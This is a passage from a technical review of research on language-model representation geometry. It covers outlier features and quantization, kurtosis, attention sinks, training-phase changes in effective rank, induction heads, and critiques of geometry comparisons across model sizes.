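Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) ran more controlled experiments at Cohere in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. They trained several versions of a 6-billion-parameter model with the same architecture, varying the weight decay, the number format and two other settings. The models had similar scores on a range of tasks before quantization, except for one version with an extreme setting. The study reports these scores rather than losses.

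After 8-bit quantization, average scores fell by 1.36 per cent for models trained with a weight decay of 0.001 but by only 0.09 per cent for those trained with 0.1. This agrees with what Kulkarni and colleagues saw in their smallest models. The number format used in training also mattered. Developers often train in one of two 16-bit formats, fp16 or bf16, and bf16 can represent a much wider range of magnitudes. In one layer the researchers examined, the rounding error after quantization was 6.9 times larger for the model trained in fp16 than for the one trained in bf16.

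They then used the best settings to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. Quantization changed the largest model's average score by well under 1 per cent, while OPT-66B, the Meta OPT model closest in size, lost about 42 per cent on a similar set of tasks. This is strong evidence that large models do not have to lose much performance when quantized.

The comparison between OPT and the models trained by Ahmadian and colleagues rules out the idea that every transformer above about 6 billion parameters develops outliers of the kind Dettmers and colleagues described, but it is weaker evidence about which settings prevent them. Ahmadian and colleagues found no outlier coordinates in any of their models when they applied Dettmers and colleagues' threshold of 6, even in the models that quantized relatively badly. They also tried other criteria, but none clearly tracked how badly a model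 quantized. The settings they varied thus explain differences among their own models, but the much larger gap between these models and OPT may have other causes.

### Normalisation and the optimiser

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, avoided a fixed threshold by using kurtosis, a measure of how unequal the coordinates are. For each of the $d$ coordinates, they took the root mean square $s_j$ of its values across inputs and calculated

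$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2}$$

The kurtosis is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and $d$ if only one is non-zero. In a model of width $d = 768$, it is about 91 if one coordinate is 20 times as large as each of the others.

Earlier researchers had blamed outliers on the learned factors in the normalisation steps. He et al. removed these factors and still got outliers, so they removed the normalisation steps themselves. Transformers usually train badly without these steps, so the researchers also had to reduce the size of each block's update to the hidden state and control the attention scores so that heads would not put all their weight on a single token.

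At 1.2 billion parameters, the new design and the ordinary one both had a perplexity of 13.9, so their losses differed by less than 0.01 nats. The largest comparison used models with 7 billion parameters, just above the size at which Dettmers and colleagues had reported the sudden change. Their losses were also about equal, but the kurtosis, averaged over layers, rose above 600 in the ordinary model and stayed below 10 in the new one.

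A change of design largely removed outliers while the loss curve stayed almost the same. This is the clearest evidence against treating outliers as a consequence of low loss, though they had seemed to emerge first with scale and then with falling perplexity. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than usual, but a longer run with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens gave a similar result, with kurtosis at least ten times lower throughout training. Just before the unembedding, however, the two designs tended to have similar kurtosis.

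The researchers found a partial explanation in how similar the hidden states of different tokens are. Suppose that the rows of a matrix $X$ are $n$ hidden states of width $d$, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\cdot\text{kurtosis}+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^TX)_{ij}^2=\sum_{a,b}(XX^T)_{ab}^2$$

The right side adds up the squared dot products between all pairs of hidden states. If every state has the same length, it equals $nd^2$ when the states are perpendicular and $n^2d^2$ when they are identical. Strong anisotropy makes the right side large, so the left side must grow too. This growth can come from the kurtosis, from the second term, which measures how strongly different coordinates vary together, or from both. In the ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis was also the most anisotropic, and both measures peaked at about the same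 time in training. The equation makes this pattern plausible but does not require it.

Kurtosis depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the vector $(60, 0, 0, 0)$ can turn it into $(30, 30, 30, 30)$, which lowers its kurtosis from 4 to 1 without changing its length. Some quantization methods remove outliers by rotating a trained model's hidden states and adjusting the weights to compensate, which leaves the loss before rounding unchanged.

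Training usually does favour particular coordinates, because AdamW, the standard optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. He and colleagues compared it with SOAP, an optimiser that first rotates the weights and then applies the same kind of adjustment. They trained small models with 125 million parameters and quantized both the weights and the activations to 8 bits. The losses below are the logarithms of the perplexities they report:

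| Design | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Loss (nats) | Loss after quantization (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AdamW | 61.4 | 2.73 | 4.08 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 2.71 | 2.84 |
| No standard normalisation | AdamW | 12.0 | 2.71 | 2.75 |
| Ordinary | SOAP | 5.1 | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 2.68 | 2.75 |
| No standard normalisation | SOAP | 1.2 | 2.69 | 2.70 |

Before quantization, all six losses were within 0.05 nats of each other, while the kurtosis ranged from 1.2 to 61.4. Changing only the optimiser reduced the ordinary model's kurtosis by a factor of 12 and slightly lowered its loss. Quantization generally raised the loss more in models with high kurtosis, but not always. The ordinary model trained with SOAP had a kurtosis of 5.1, and its loss rose by 0.10 nats, more than twice the increase for the third model in the table, which had a kurtosis of 12.0.

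Some ways of reducing outliers did harm the loss. AdamW has a setting that limits how much step sizes can differ between weights. Raising this setting brought the 7-billion-parameter model's kurtosis below 10 but made training converge considerably more slowly.

### Attention sinks and gates

An attention head uses a softmax to set the weight on each token, so its weights must add up to 1. If no token is relevant, the head must still assign all of the weight. Researchers call a place that collects this spare weight an attention sink. In ordinary transformers it is often the first token of the text.

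Gao and colleagues gave some of their sparse transformers a built-in sink by adding a learned constant $b$ to each head's softmax. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If ten tokens all have a score of 0, an ordinary attention head gives each one a weight of 0.1. Adding a sink with a constant score $b$ of 5 reduces each weight to about 0.006, so the head contributes almost nothing. Adding sinks made the attention circuits cleaner and had little effect on the loss. The bracket-counting circuit uses a sink as a threshold. Its second attention head stays nearly inactive until the signal for nested brackets is strong enough to outweigh the sink's constant score.

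Gated attention, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023 to reduce outliers, multiplies a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, giving the head another way to contribute nothing. Using Bondarenko and colleagues' training settings, He and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 4.5 for the gated model and 25.6 for the ordinary one. The gated model also had a slightly lower loss, 2.75 nats versus 2.77.

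The benefit depended on those settings, which included dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Training the gated model without dropout lowered its loss from 2.75 to 2.71 nats but raised its kurtosis from 4.5 to 28.8. After quantization, the model trained with dropout had the lower loss, at 2.79 nats compared with 2.93 for the one trained without it.

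## Three geometric phases during training

Two finished models usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why their hidden states differ. Within a single training run, the architecture, data and settings stay the same while the loss falls. Some developers of open models release checkpoints from throughout training, so outsiders can follow the geometry as it develops.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of the final hidden states during training in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and then fell again.

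### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues ran each checkpoint on 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. For every passage they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token. They then calculated the variance of these 15,000 vectors along each principal direction and summarised the variances in two ways. One was the effective rank, computed from each direction's share of the variance. The other was spectral decay, the exponent $\alpha$ in

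$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th largest direction. A larger $\alpha$ means that a few directions hold more of the variance. If a cloud with 1,000 directions followed this law exactly, its effective rank would be about 790 for $\alpha = 0.5$, 180 for $\alpha = 1$ and 19 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

| Phase | Name in the paper | Effective rank | What else happens |
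|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Warmup | Falls rapidly | The learning rate is still climbing |
| Expansion | Entropy-seeking | Grows to two or three times its low point | Predictions come to match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression | Compression-seeking | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

The collapse is short. OLMo-2 models train on about 4 trillion tokens, and Li and colleagues illustrate the collapse with text from the 7-billion-parameter model after 5 billion tokens, roughly 0.1 per cent of the run. At that point, the model continued one prompt by repeating the word "dark". By 3.9 trillion tokens, it was writing coherent stories. The researchers identify the later phases by turning points in the curves, not by fixed token counts.

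The pattern also appeared in the middle layers and did not depend on the number of passages, their length or the choice of test text. There may be more than three phases, however, since further expansion and compression seemed to follow late in training in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 run.

A falling effective rank can also mean either that the dominant directions are expanding or that the others are contracting, because effective rank depends only on each direction's share of the total variance. The paper's main abstract describes compression as keeping the variance in the dominant directions while the others contract. Another abstract of the paper, listed on Google's research site under Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), describes it as expansion along the dominant directions only. If four directions have variances of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3.2. Doubling the largest variance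 lowers it to 2.4, and so does halving the other three.

### Short phrases first, longer contexts later

To interpret the expansion, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple counting model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that run was at most four tokens long in 72 per cent of cases. They measured the rank correlation between the probabilities the two models gave the answers, which they call memorisation. This measures how closely Pythia's predictions match phrase statistics, not whether it can recite passages.

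In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlation rose during expansion and peaked towards the end. During compression it levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose steeply. Li and colleagues infer that the models first learned short-range statistics and then how to combine information over longer distances. The inference is reasonable, but TriviaQA also tests knowledge of facts, so better use of distant text may not fully explain the improvement.

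Accuracy on SciQ, the science questions that Godey and colleagues also used, improved both during expansion, when effective rank was rising, and during compression, when it was falling. Effective rank therefore cannot serve as a simple index of ability. Across all checkpoints, the correlation between rank and SciQ accuracy was between −0.62 and −0.89 in the six models tested. Two quantities that each drift in one direction over most of a training run will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

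A further experiment complicates the idea that compression concentrates useful information in the dominant directions. Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from the hidden states, or kept only those ten, and tested the models on SciQ again:

| Model | All directions | Without the top ten | Only the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% |

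Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. The models barely needed the directions with the most variance for this task and relied on the many directions with less. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, reached a similar conclusion using probes for facts such as a person's occupation. In the transformers they studied, the dominant direction contained no more of this information than the dominant direction in Mamba, a recurrent design that spreads its variance much more evenly. A fall in effective rank may therefore reflect growth in directions that matter little for the tasks that improve.

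### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues propose that the phases result from two ordinary features of language modelling. Some tokens are far more common than others, and a model's width is far smaller than its vocabulary. They tested the idea in a model that computes features $f$ as a linear function of the input and multiplies them by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. Under gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the two change at the rates

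$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\eta A W^{T}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta f^{T} A$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ holds the errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If $f$ and $W$ start out suitably balanced, they share their singular values, and each singular value $\sigma_i$ follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i$$

Here $g_i$ measures how closely the current errors line up with direction $i$. At the start, common tokens account for most of the error, so the model learns them first.

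In the simulation, the features of common classes separate first, and the directions of $f$ and $W$ align. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about those classes, which raises the effective rank. When the rare classes separate, the model has no unused dimensions, so it encodes them along existing directions. The largest of these directions grows fastest, and the effective rank falls.

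Li and colleagues emphasise that larger directions grow faster, in proportion to their size. That rule alone cannot cause compression. If two singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10 per cent per step, their ratio stays at 2 and the effective rank does not change. Compression requires $g_i$ to be larger for the dominant direction, and the evidence for this comes from the simulation, not the growth rule.

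The control experiments support the proposed conditions. When the classes were equally common, the effective rank kept rising and compression did not occur. The same happened with three dimensions for four classes. Three dimensions are enough because adding a constant to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the compression.

These results identify a mechanism sufficient to produce the phases in a very simple model. The derivation assumes that learning one example does not affect the predictions for another, an assumption Li and colleagues call unrealistic. The mechanism also offers little help in predicting when the phases begin and end, because practically every language model meets its conditions of skewed token frequencies and a width below the vocabulary size.

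### Geometry after pretraining

Li and colleagues also tracked the effective rank through three later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. They used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to instructions | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of responses, one preferred to the other | Rises |
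| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own attempts at problems with checkable answers | Falls |

They connect the fall during reinforcement learning to the model's answers becoming less varied. On problems from an American mathematics competition, they measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than it had at the start with 16 attempts, but worse with 256.

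Such a reversal can happen when a model becomes more reliable on some problems and stops solving others. A model that has a 1 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt would solve about 15 per cent of problems with 16 attempts and 92 per cent with 256. A model that always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest would score 60 per cent with either number of attempts. The falling rank is consistent with this narrowing, but Li and colleagues did not test whether altering the rank changes the variety of outputs. The three stages also ran in a fixed order on one model, so the effect of each may depend on the stages before it.

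For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers took checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pretraining and trained each on conversations that Anthropic had collected. Longer pretraining lowered the loss on held-out conversations from that collection, but on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions, the loss stopped improving or got slightly worse. They also trained a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had another language model judge the two copies' answers. As pretraining went on, the copy trained on Anthropic's conversations won fewer of these comparisons, falling from 14 to 9 per cent.

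Li and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, and note that its effective rank rose over the same period. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic data, late checkpoints performed about as well as the final one, so the win rate may have fallen because the copies fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm improved. The experiment varied the length of pretraining, which changes much more than the effective rank.

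The abstract on Google's site adds that the best checkpoint for supervised fine-tuning comes around the end of the first compression phase, well before factual accuracy peaks. If this holds for other models, developers could use geometry to choose which checkpoint to fine-tune.

### How widely the phases recur

Li and colleagues found the three phases at every model size they examined, but the Pythia models are not independent tests because they were trained on the same text in the same order, and the researchers had no repeated runs with different random seeds. Later studies have had mixed results.

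In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1.4B with different measures and interpreted its training as a phase transition. At each layer, they measured how many directions the tokens within a document vary along and how clearly the document's average differs from those of other documents. Later in training, but not at first, successive layers moved nearby values of these measures towards the point around which eight trained models had settled. This transition is in how the geometry changes from layer to layer, so finding it does not test whether the effective rank falls, rises and falls again during training.

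*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports changes consistent with expansion and compression in models trained for the study. The timing and degree of these changes varied between layers. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a randomly initialised model trained on time series went through collapse and then expansion. A model already trained on language seemed to skip the collapse, which suggests that collapse is part of organising random hidden states.

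However, *NITP* (2026) found that under ordinary next-token training the effective rank fell quickly and never recovered, while the average cosine similarity between tokens in the last layer rose throughout. Differences in the training runs or in how the rank was calculated might explain the conflict, but for now the result is evidence against the phases being universal.

The timing of changes also depends on the measure. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Pythia's global geometry took much longer to settle than its local structure. After 5,000 steps, about 4 per cent of training, tokens in Pythia already had largely the same nearest neighbours as in a fully trained Mamba model. A researcher who tracked only nearest neighbours could have missed later changes in the global geometry.

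In small models, a late fall in rank may not indicate progress. Li and colleagues report the phases in Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Godey and colleagues had found that the smallest of these models became highly anisotropic late in training while their performance got worse. The same geometric trend can therefore accompany either improvement or deterioration, depending on the model.

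Li and colleagues call their evidence primarily correlational. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a study of much smaller networks, bears more directly on cause. These networks memorise their training examples quickly, then much later suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly. All 29 transformers that made this transition had memorised their examples within 250 steps, but the transition began anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The effective rank of a weight matrix dropped sharply at each network's own transition. Before then, these networks used as many directions as a network that never made the transition.

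The close timing suggests that compression and generalisation are connected. However, the drop came after the transition had started, so compression is unlikely to have triggered it. The models studied were not language models, and the study measured weights instead of hidden states.

### Whether loss misses the phases

If the loss falls steadily throughout a single run, each loss value occurs only once. The loss therefore identifies the checkpoint and its geometry, no matter how often the effective rank changes direction. But the smooth loss curve doesn't show where those changes happen.

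A forecaster could supply that information if the rank always peaked at the same loss. Dettmers and colleagues found such a relationship between outlier features and perplexity. Li and colleagues plotted geometry against training progress, so their results do not show whether the turning points occur at similar losses in different models.

A finer breakdown of the loss might also reveal the phases. Suppose that 90 per cent of tokens are predictable from the few tokens before them and the rest depend on more distant text:

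| Tokens | Loss at the start of expansion | Loss at the peak in rank | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from nearby text (90%) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dependent on distant text (10%) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.65 |

The average loss falls throughout training, but the two groups improve at different times. Li and colleagues did not split the loss in this way. Their comparison with the counting model suggests that a split would show some sign of the phases, because the comparison uses only the models' output probabilities and its trend still changes near the peak in effective rank. The claim that loss does not reveal the phases is therefore well supported for the average loss but untested for the losses on individual tokens. Even a successful split would show only when the phases occur, not the effective rank.

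### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

An earlier discovery shows that a change inside a model can be visible even in the average loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Farrow Lane" and "Farrow" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of "Lane". This usually takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record which token came before each position.

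Induction heads formed within a short period early in training, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve at the same time. Olsson and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from having more preceding text by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. Most of that gain appeared during the same short period.

Models with a single layer formed no induction heads and had no bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could form them, these models improved in the same way. This is stronger causal evidence than Li and colleagues have for the geometric phases, because it comes from changing the conditions under which the structure can form. However, the researchers could not have identified the mechanism from the bump alone and had to examine the attention heads.

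### A representation that improves predictably

Internal structure can also change as smoothly as the loss does. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which the ideal internal representation is known. A random process with three hidden states produced the sequences, emitting one of three symbols at each step. The best possible predictor tracks how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities add up to 1, so each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle.

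Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps. At regular intervals, he fitted a linear probe to recover the ideal beliefs from the last layer's activations and recorded its mean squared error. After a brief initial period, both this error and the excess loss (the loss above that of the ideal predictor) fell roughly as power laws in the number of training steps.

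The trend did not last in one transformer that trained for 100 million steps. The probe's error fell for about the first 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a representation close, but not identical, to the ideal one. For example, if a value moves from 1 towards 0 and the ideal is 0.1, its distance from the ideal falls to zero, then rises towards 0.1. A simple version of this account did not fit the measurements quantitatively, and he claims only that the improvement was smooth and roughly followed a power law before the error began to rise.

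Loss and representation are unusually closely linked here because the process has three symbols and three hidden states, so the ideal probabilities for the next symbol determine the ideal beliefs. A network that predicts almost perfectly must therefore have nearly all the information about those beliefs in its last layer, although a linear probe might not be able to read it. The study varied only the length of training, not the size of the network. Repeating the measurement on a language model would be much harder, because nobody knows the ideal representation of ordinary text.

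## Geometry measured across model sizes

Several recent studies have looked for a property of the hidden states that changes consistently with parameter count, but most are preprints that compare only one or two sizes per model family. The trends they report are weak, differ between families, or are hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the models.

### Tree-likeness in two sizes of Qwen

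Yang and colleagues measured tree-likeness with a test that takes four points at a time. Four points $a, b, c, d$ can form two pairs in three ways. For each way, the test adds the distances within the pairs:

$$d(a,b)+d(c,d),\qquad d(a,c)+d(b,d),\qquad d(a,d)+d(b,c)$$

If the distances run along the branches of a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. The test therefore measures half the difference between them, which is zero for a perfect fit. Yang and colleagues sampled 2,000 groups of four tokens for each prompt and layer. To remove the effect of overall scale, they divided the result by the largest distance between any two tokens.

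For example, suppose a branch of length 2 has two twigs of length 1 at each end, and the four points are the tips of the twigs. The sums are 4, 8 and 8, so the score is 0. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give sums of 2, 2 and 2.83. Half the difference between the two largest sums is 0.41, and dividing by the diagonal gives a score of 0.29.

The study compared models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters in two series, Qwen2.5 and the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-Math. These are the changes in the median final-layer score from the smaller model to the larger one:

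| Prompts | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| Programming tasks | +0.021 | +0.093 |
| Pronoun puzzles | −0.022 | +0.039 |
| Questions that invite common errors | −0.051 | +0.031 |
| All prompts together | −0.029 | +0.035 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model was more tree-like on two kinds of prompt and less so on the other two, while the larger mathematics model was less tree-like on all four. Specialised training had a bigger effect than size. On programming tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.676, while the coding model of the same size scored 0.438.

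Scores also varied by layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the middle layers scored above 0.99 on every kind of prompt, and the last layer scored between 0.55 and 0.68. The smaller models' middle layers also scored close to 1, so size had its visible effect mostly in the first few layers and those near the end.

However, these scores cannot come from the formula in the paper. The study used straight-line distances, for which the triangle inequality and Ptolemy's inequality together imply that a square gives the highest possible score, 0.293, in any number of dimensions. Every median in the paper's tables exceeds that limit. A missing factor of two would raise the limit only to 0.586. Until the researchers explain how they calculated the scores, even the small differences between model sizes are hard to interpret.

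### Emotions in twelve small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports much stronger trends with size. The study covered six model sizes from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Jeong ran the models on short passages describing 20 emotions and a neutral state, averaged the hidden states for each of the 21 categories, and subtracted the overall mean. The analysis used the layer where the resulting vectors had the lowest average pairwise cosine similarity.

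At that layer, Jeong measured anisotropy on 20 neutral sentences and the standard deviation of the cosines between emotion vectors. These are the rank correlations across the twelve models:

| Measure | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anisotropy | Width | −0.88 |
| Anisotropy | Parameter count | −0.82 |
| Standard deviation of emotion cosines | Parameter count | −0.89 |
| Relative depth of the chosen layer | Parameter count | −0.48 |

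The last correlation was not statistically significant. Jeong concludes that larger models spread out their hidden states and differentiate emotions more clearly, while the best layer depends mainly on the model family.

The twelve models are closer to six independent data points, because the base and instruction-tuned versions arranged the emotions almost identically in five of the six pairs. Almost every size also comes from a different family, so a difference between developers could look like an effect of size. The exception is Llama, which has a 3-billion-parameter model from one release and an 8-billion-parameter model from another. Between these two, anisotropy rose from 0.627 to 0.680 and the standard deviation rose from 0.103 to 0.106. Both changes go against the overall trend, though they may be noise.

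The conclusion about differentiation also conflicts with the paper's definition. Jeong defines a high standard deviation as a sign that a model differentiates emotions well. By that definition, the negative correlation means that larger models differentiate emotions less well.

Defining separation as the standard deviation of pairwise cosines is questionable, because a lower standard deviation can mean better separation. If two of four equal-length emotion vectors point left and two point right, two of the pairwise cosines are 1 and the other four are −1. The standard deviation is high, at 0.94, even though the emotions within each pair are indistinguishable. If the four vectors instead point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every cosine is −1/3 and the standard deviation is zero, even though all four emotions are clearly separate.

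The average cosine is −1/3 in both cases. Subtracting the mean makes the vectors add up to zero, and if they also have equal lengths, their average cosine depends only on how many there are. For 21 such vectors, it is −0.05. The method therefore selects a layer partly by how equal the vectors' lengths are, and not necessarily by how well the layer separates the emotions.

The evidence that the position of the best layer depends on the model family comes mainly from the two Llama models, whose chosen layers were 39 and 38 per cent of the way through the network. The other families had only one size each. Instruction tuning moved the chosen layer from 35 to 58 per cent of the depth in Gemma-3 1B and from 54 to 46 per cent in SmolLM2, so the position can vary within a family.

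### Reasoning at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) argues that scale reorganises how models reason about some subjects but not others. Anderson compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Supreme Court opinions, school mathematics problems, expert-level science questions and programming tasks. Each model wrote out its reasoning, and Anderson recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and at every generated token.

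The global dimension is the number of principal directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance among the end-of-prompt states. The local dimension is the median, over answers, of the same count for the states within a single answer. Alignment measures how similar the direction of the hidden state's movement is across answers. Each answer's movement is the change in hidden state from the end of the prompt to the last token, and alignment is the average cosine between these movements and their mean.

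| Subject | Prompts | Global dimension, 8B and 70B | Global divided by local, 8B and 70B | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 and 274 | 9.82 and 0.98 | +0.22 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 and 501 | 9.82 and 9.82 | −0.01 |
| Science | 500 | 237 and 235 | 4.65 and 1.03 | +0.15 |
| Code | 164 | 115 and 92 | 1.12 and 1.10 | +0.18 |

Anderson describes the change in law as "crystallization" and treats the geometry of mathematics and science as essentially unaffected by scale.

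The repeated values may instead reflect a limit on how many directions were computed. Dividing each global dimension by its global-to-local ratio gives a local dimension of 51 for law at 8 billion parameters, science at 8 billion and mathematics at both sizes. A program would return exactly 501 and 51 if it computed at most 500 global and 50 local directions and reported one more than the limit whenever those directions accounted for less than 95 per cent of the variance. The paper does not mention such limits, so this is only an inference.

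If this is right, the mathematics result shows only that both models needed more than 500 directions, and the true number could differ greatly between them. The fall in law could still be real. But the local dimension at 70 billion parameters works out at about 280 for law and 228 for science, far above the limit of 50, so the runs cannot all have used the same limits. A change in the calculation could therefore explain much of the fall in the ratios for law and science.

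The number of prompts also limits the global dimension. The 164 programming tasks can span at most 163 directions around their mean, no matter how the model represents code.

The alignment results do not depend on a limit on directions, and the increases in law, science and code were statistically significant. However, the models generated their own answers of up to 512 tokens, so the final states come from different texts. A model that more reliably finishes its answers in the requested format will end in more similar states, which could raise alignment even if it represents the subject in the same way.

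Anderson acknowledges that one cannot tell from two model sizes whether the change is sudden or gradual, and that the subjects differ in difficulty and answer format as well as content. The two models also come from different Llama releases.

### What else changes with size

Studying more sizes would help separate a trend from a difference between two particular models. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) develops a fast way to estimate the entropy of a model's representations and applies this kind of analysis to networks with 1 million to 12 billion parameters. The thesis reports that model size affects representational structure, but the full range covers several kinds of network, so size is not the only thing that varies.

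Even within one family, parameter count depends on both width and depth. Under the formula $N \approx 12nd^2$, doubling the width quadruples the parameter count, as does using four times as many layers, but the two changes could affect the hidden states differently. The models in Anderson's comparison differed in both, with width rising from 4,096 to 8,192 and the number of layers from 32 to 80. In Jeong's models, width and parameter count rose together so closely that their effects cannot be separated using the correlations.

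Width also affects how researchers should report the results. If a model with a width of 4,096 and another with a width of 8,192 both use 500 directions, the count is the same, but the share of the width falls from 12 per cent to 6 per cent. Both measures are valid, so researchers who claim that dimension falls with size need to specify which one they use.

A comparison across model sizes can hold either the number of training tokens or the number of tokens per parameter constant, but not both. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter model. A geometric difference between Pythia sizes may therefore partly reflect how long each model trained relative to its size, especially since some of the smallest models got worse late in training.

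Models from different families differ in training text, tokenizer and training method as well as size. For instance, outlier features appear to jump between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, but the models at those two sizes came from different developers.

Larger models usually have lower loss, and Yang and colleagues, Jeong, and Anderson did not compare models at equal loss. A trend with size in these studies could therefore be due to differences in loss. To separate the effects of size and loss, a researcher could train one architecture on the same text at several widths and depths, with several random seeds, and compare checkpoints that have reached the same loss. If the geometry still differed consistently between sizes, loss could not explain the difference.

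### Small distances with large effects on predictions

Even a well-controlled comparison can miss important differences if it relies on distances between hidden states. A toy model of width 2 shows why. Suppose that its unembedding rows are $(10, 0.5)$ for "cup", $(10, -0.5)$ for "glass" and $(-10, 0)$ for "banana":

| Final hidden state | Logits for cup, glass, banana | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
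| $(1, 0)$ | 10, 10, −10 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 20, 20, −20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 10.5, 9.5, −10 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |

The second and third states are both a distance of 1 from the first. Moving along the first coordinate changes the logits greatly but leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Moving along the second barely changes the logits but makes "cup" much more likely than "glass".

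Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found a similar pattern in ten language models (seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two Qwen3 models). Xu examined the 5 per cent of directions in the final hidden state that the unembedding amplifies least. For each of 1,024 web texts, Xu replaced the state's component along these directions with its average over other texts, then made random changes of the same length for comparison.

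The changes along the least amplified directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they shifted the predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and raised the loss several times as much. They changed the most likely token in 25 to 48 per cent of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 per cent for the random changes.

The explanation lies in how the two measures weight tokens. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the logit of token $t$, $p_t$ its original probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The squared distance between the old and new logits, ignoring any shift they all share, is

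$$D=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t'})^2$$

whereas for small changes the KL divergence is approximately

$$\text{KL}\approx\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t'})^2$$

Nearly all pairs of tokens include an implausible one, so these pairs dominate the distance but barely affect the divergence. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 0.5, raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a squared distance of 0.08 and a divergence of 0.02. The same change to two tokens with negligible probability gives the same distance but almost no divergence.

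Xu found that the least amplified directions, along which the whole vocabulary varies little, contained a disproportionately large share of the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens. When Xu raised the softmax temperature, which makes the probabilities more equal, these directions' disproportionate effect on predictions disappeared.

In Nielsen and colleagues' four-label example, the distance between logits overstated the difference in predictions. In Xu's experiment, it understated the difference.

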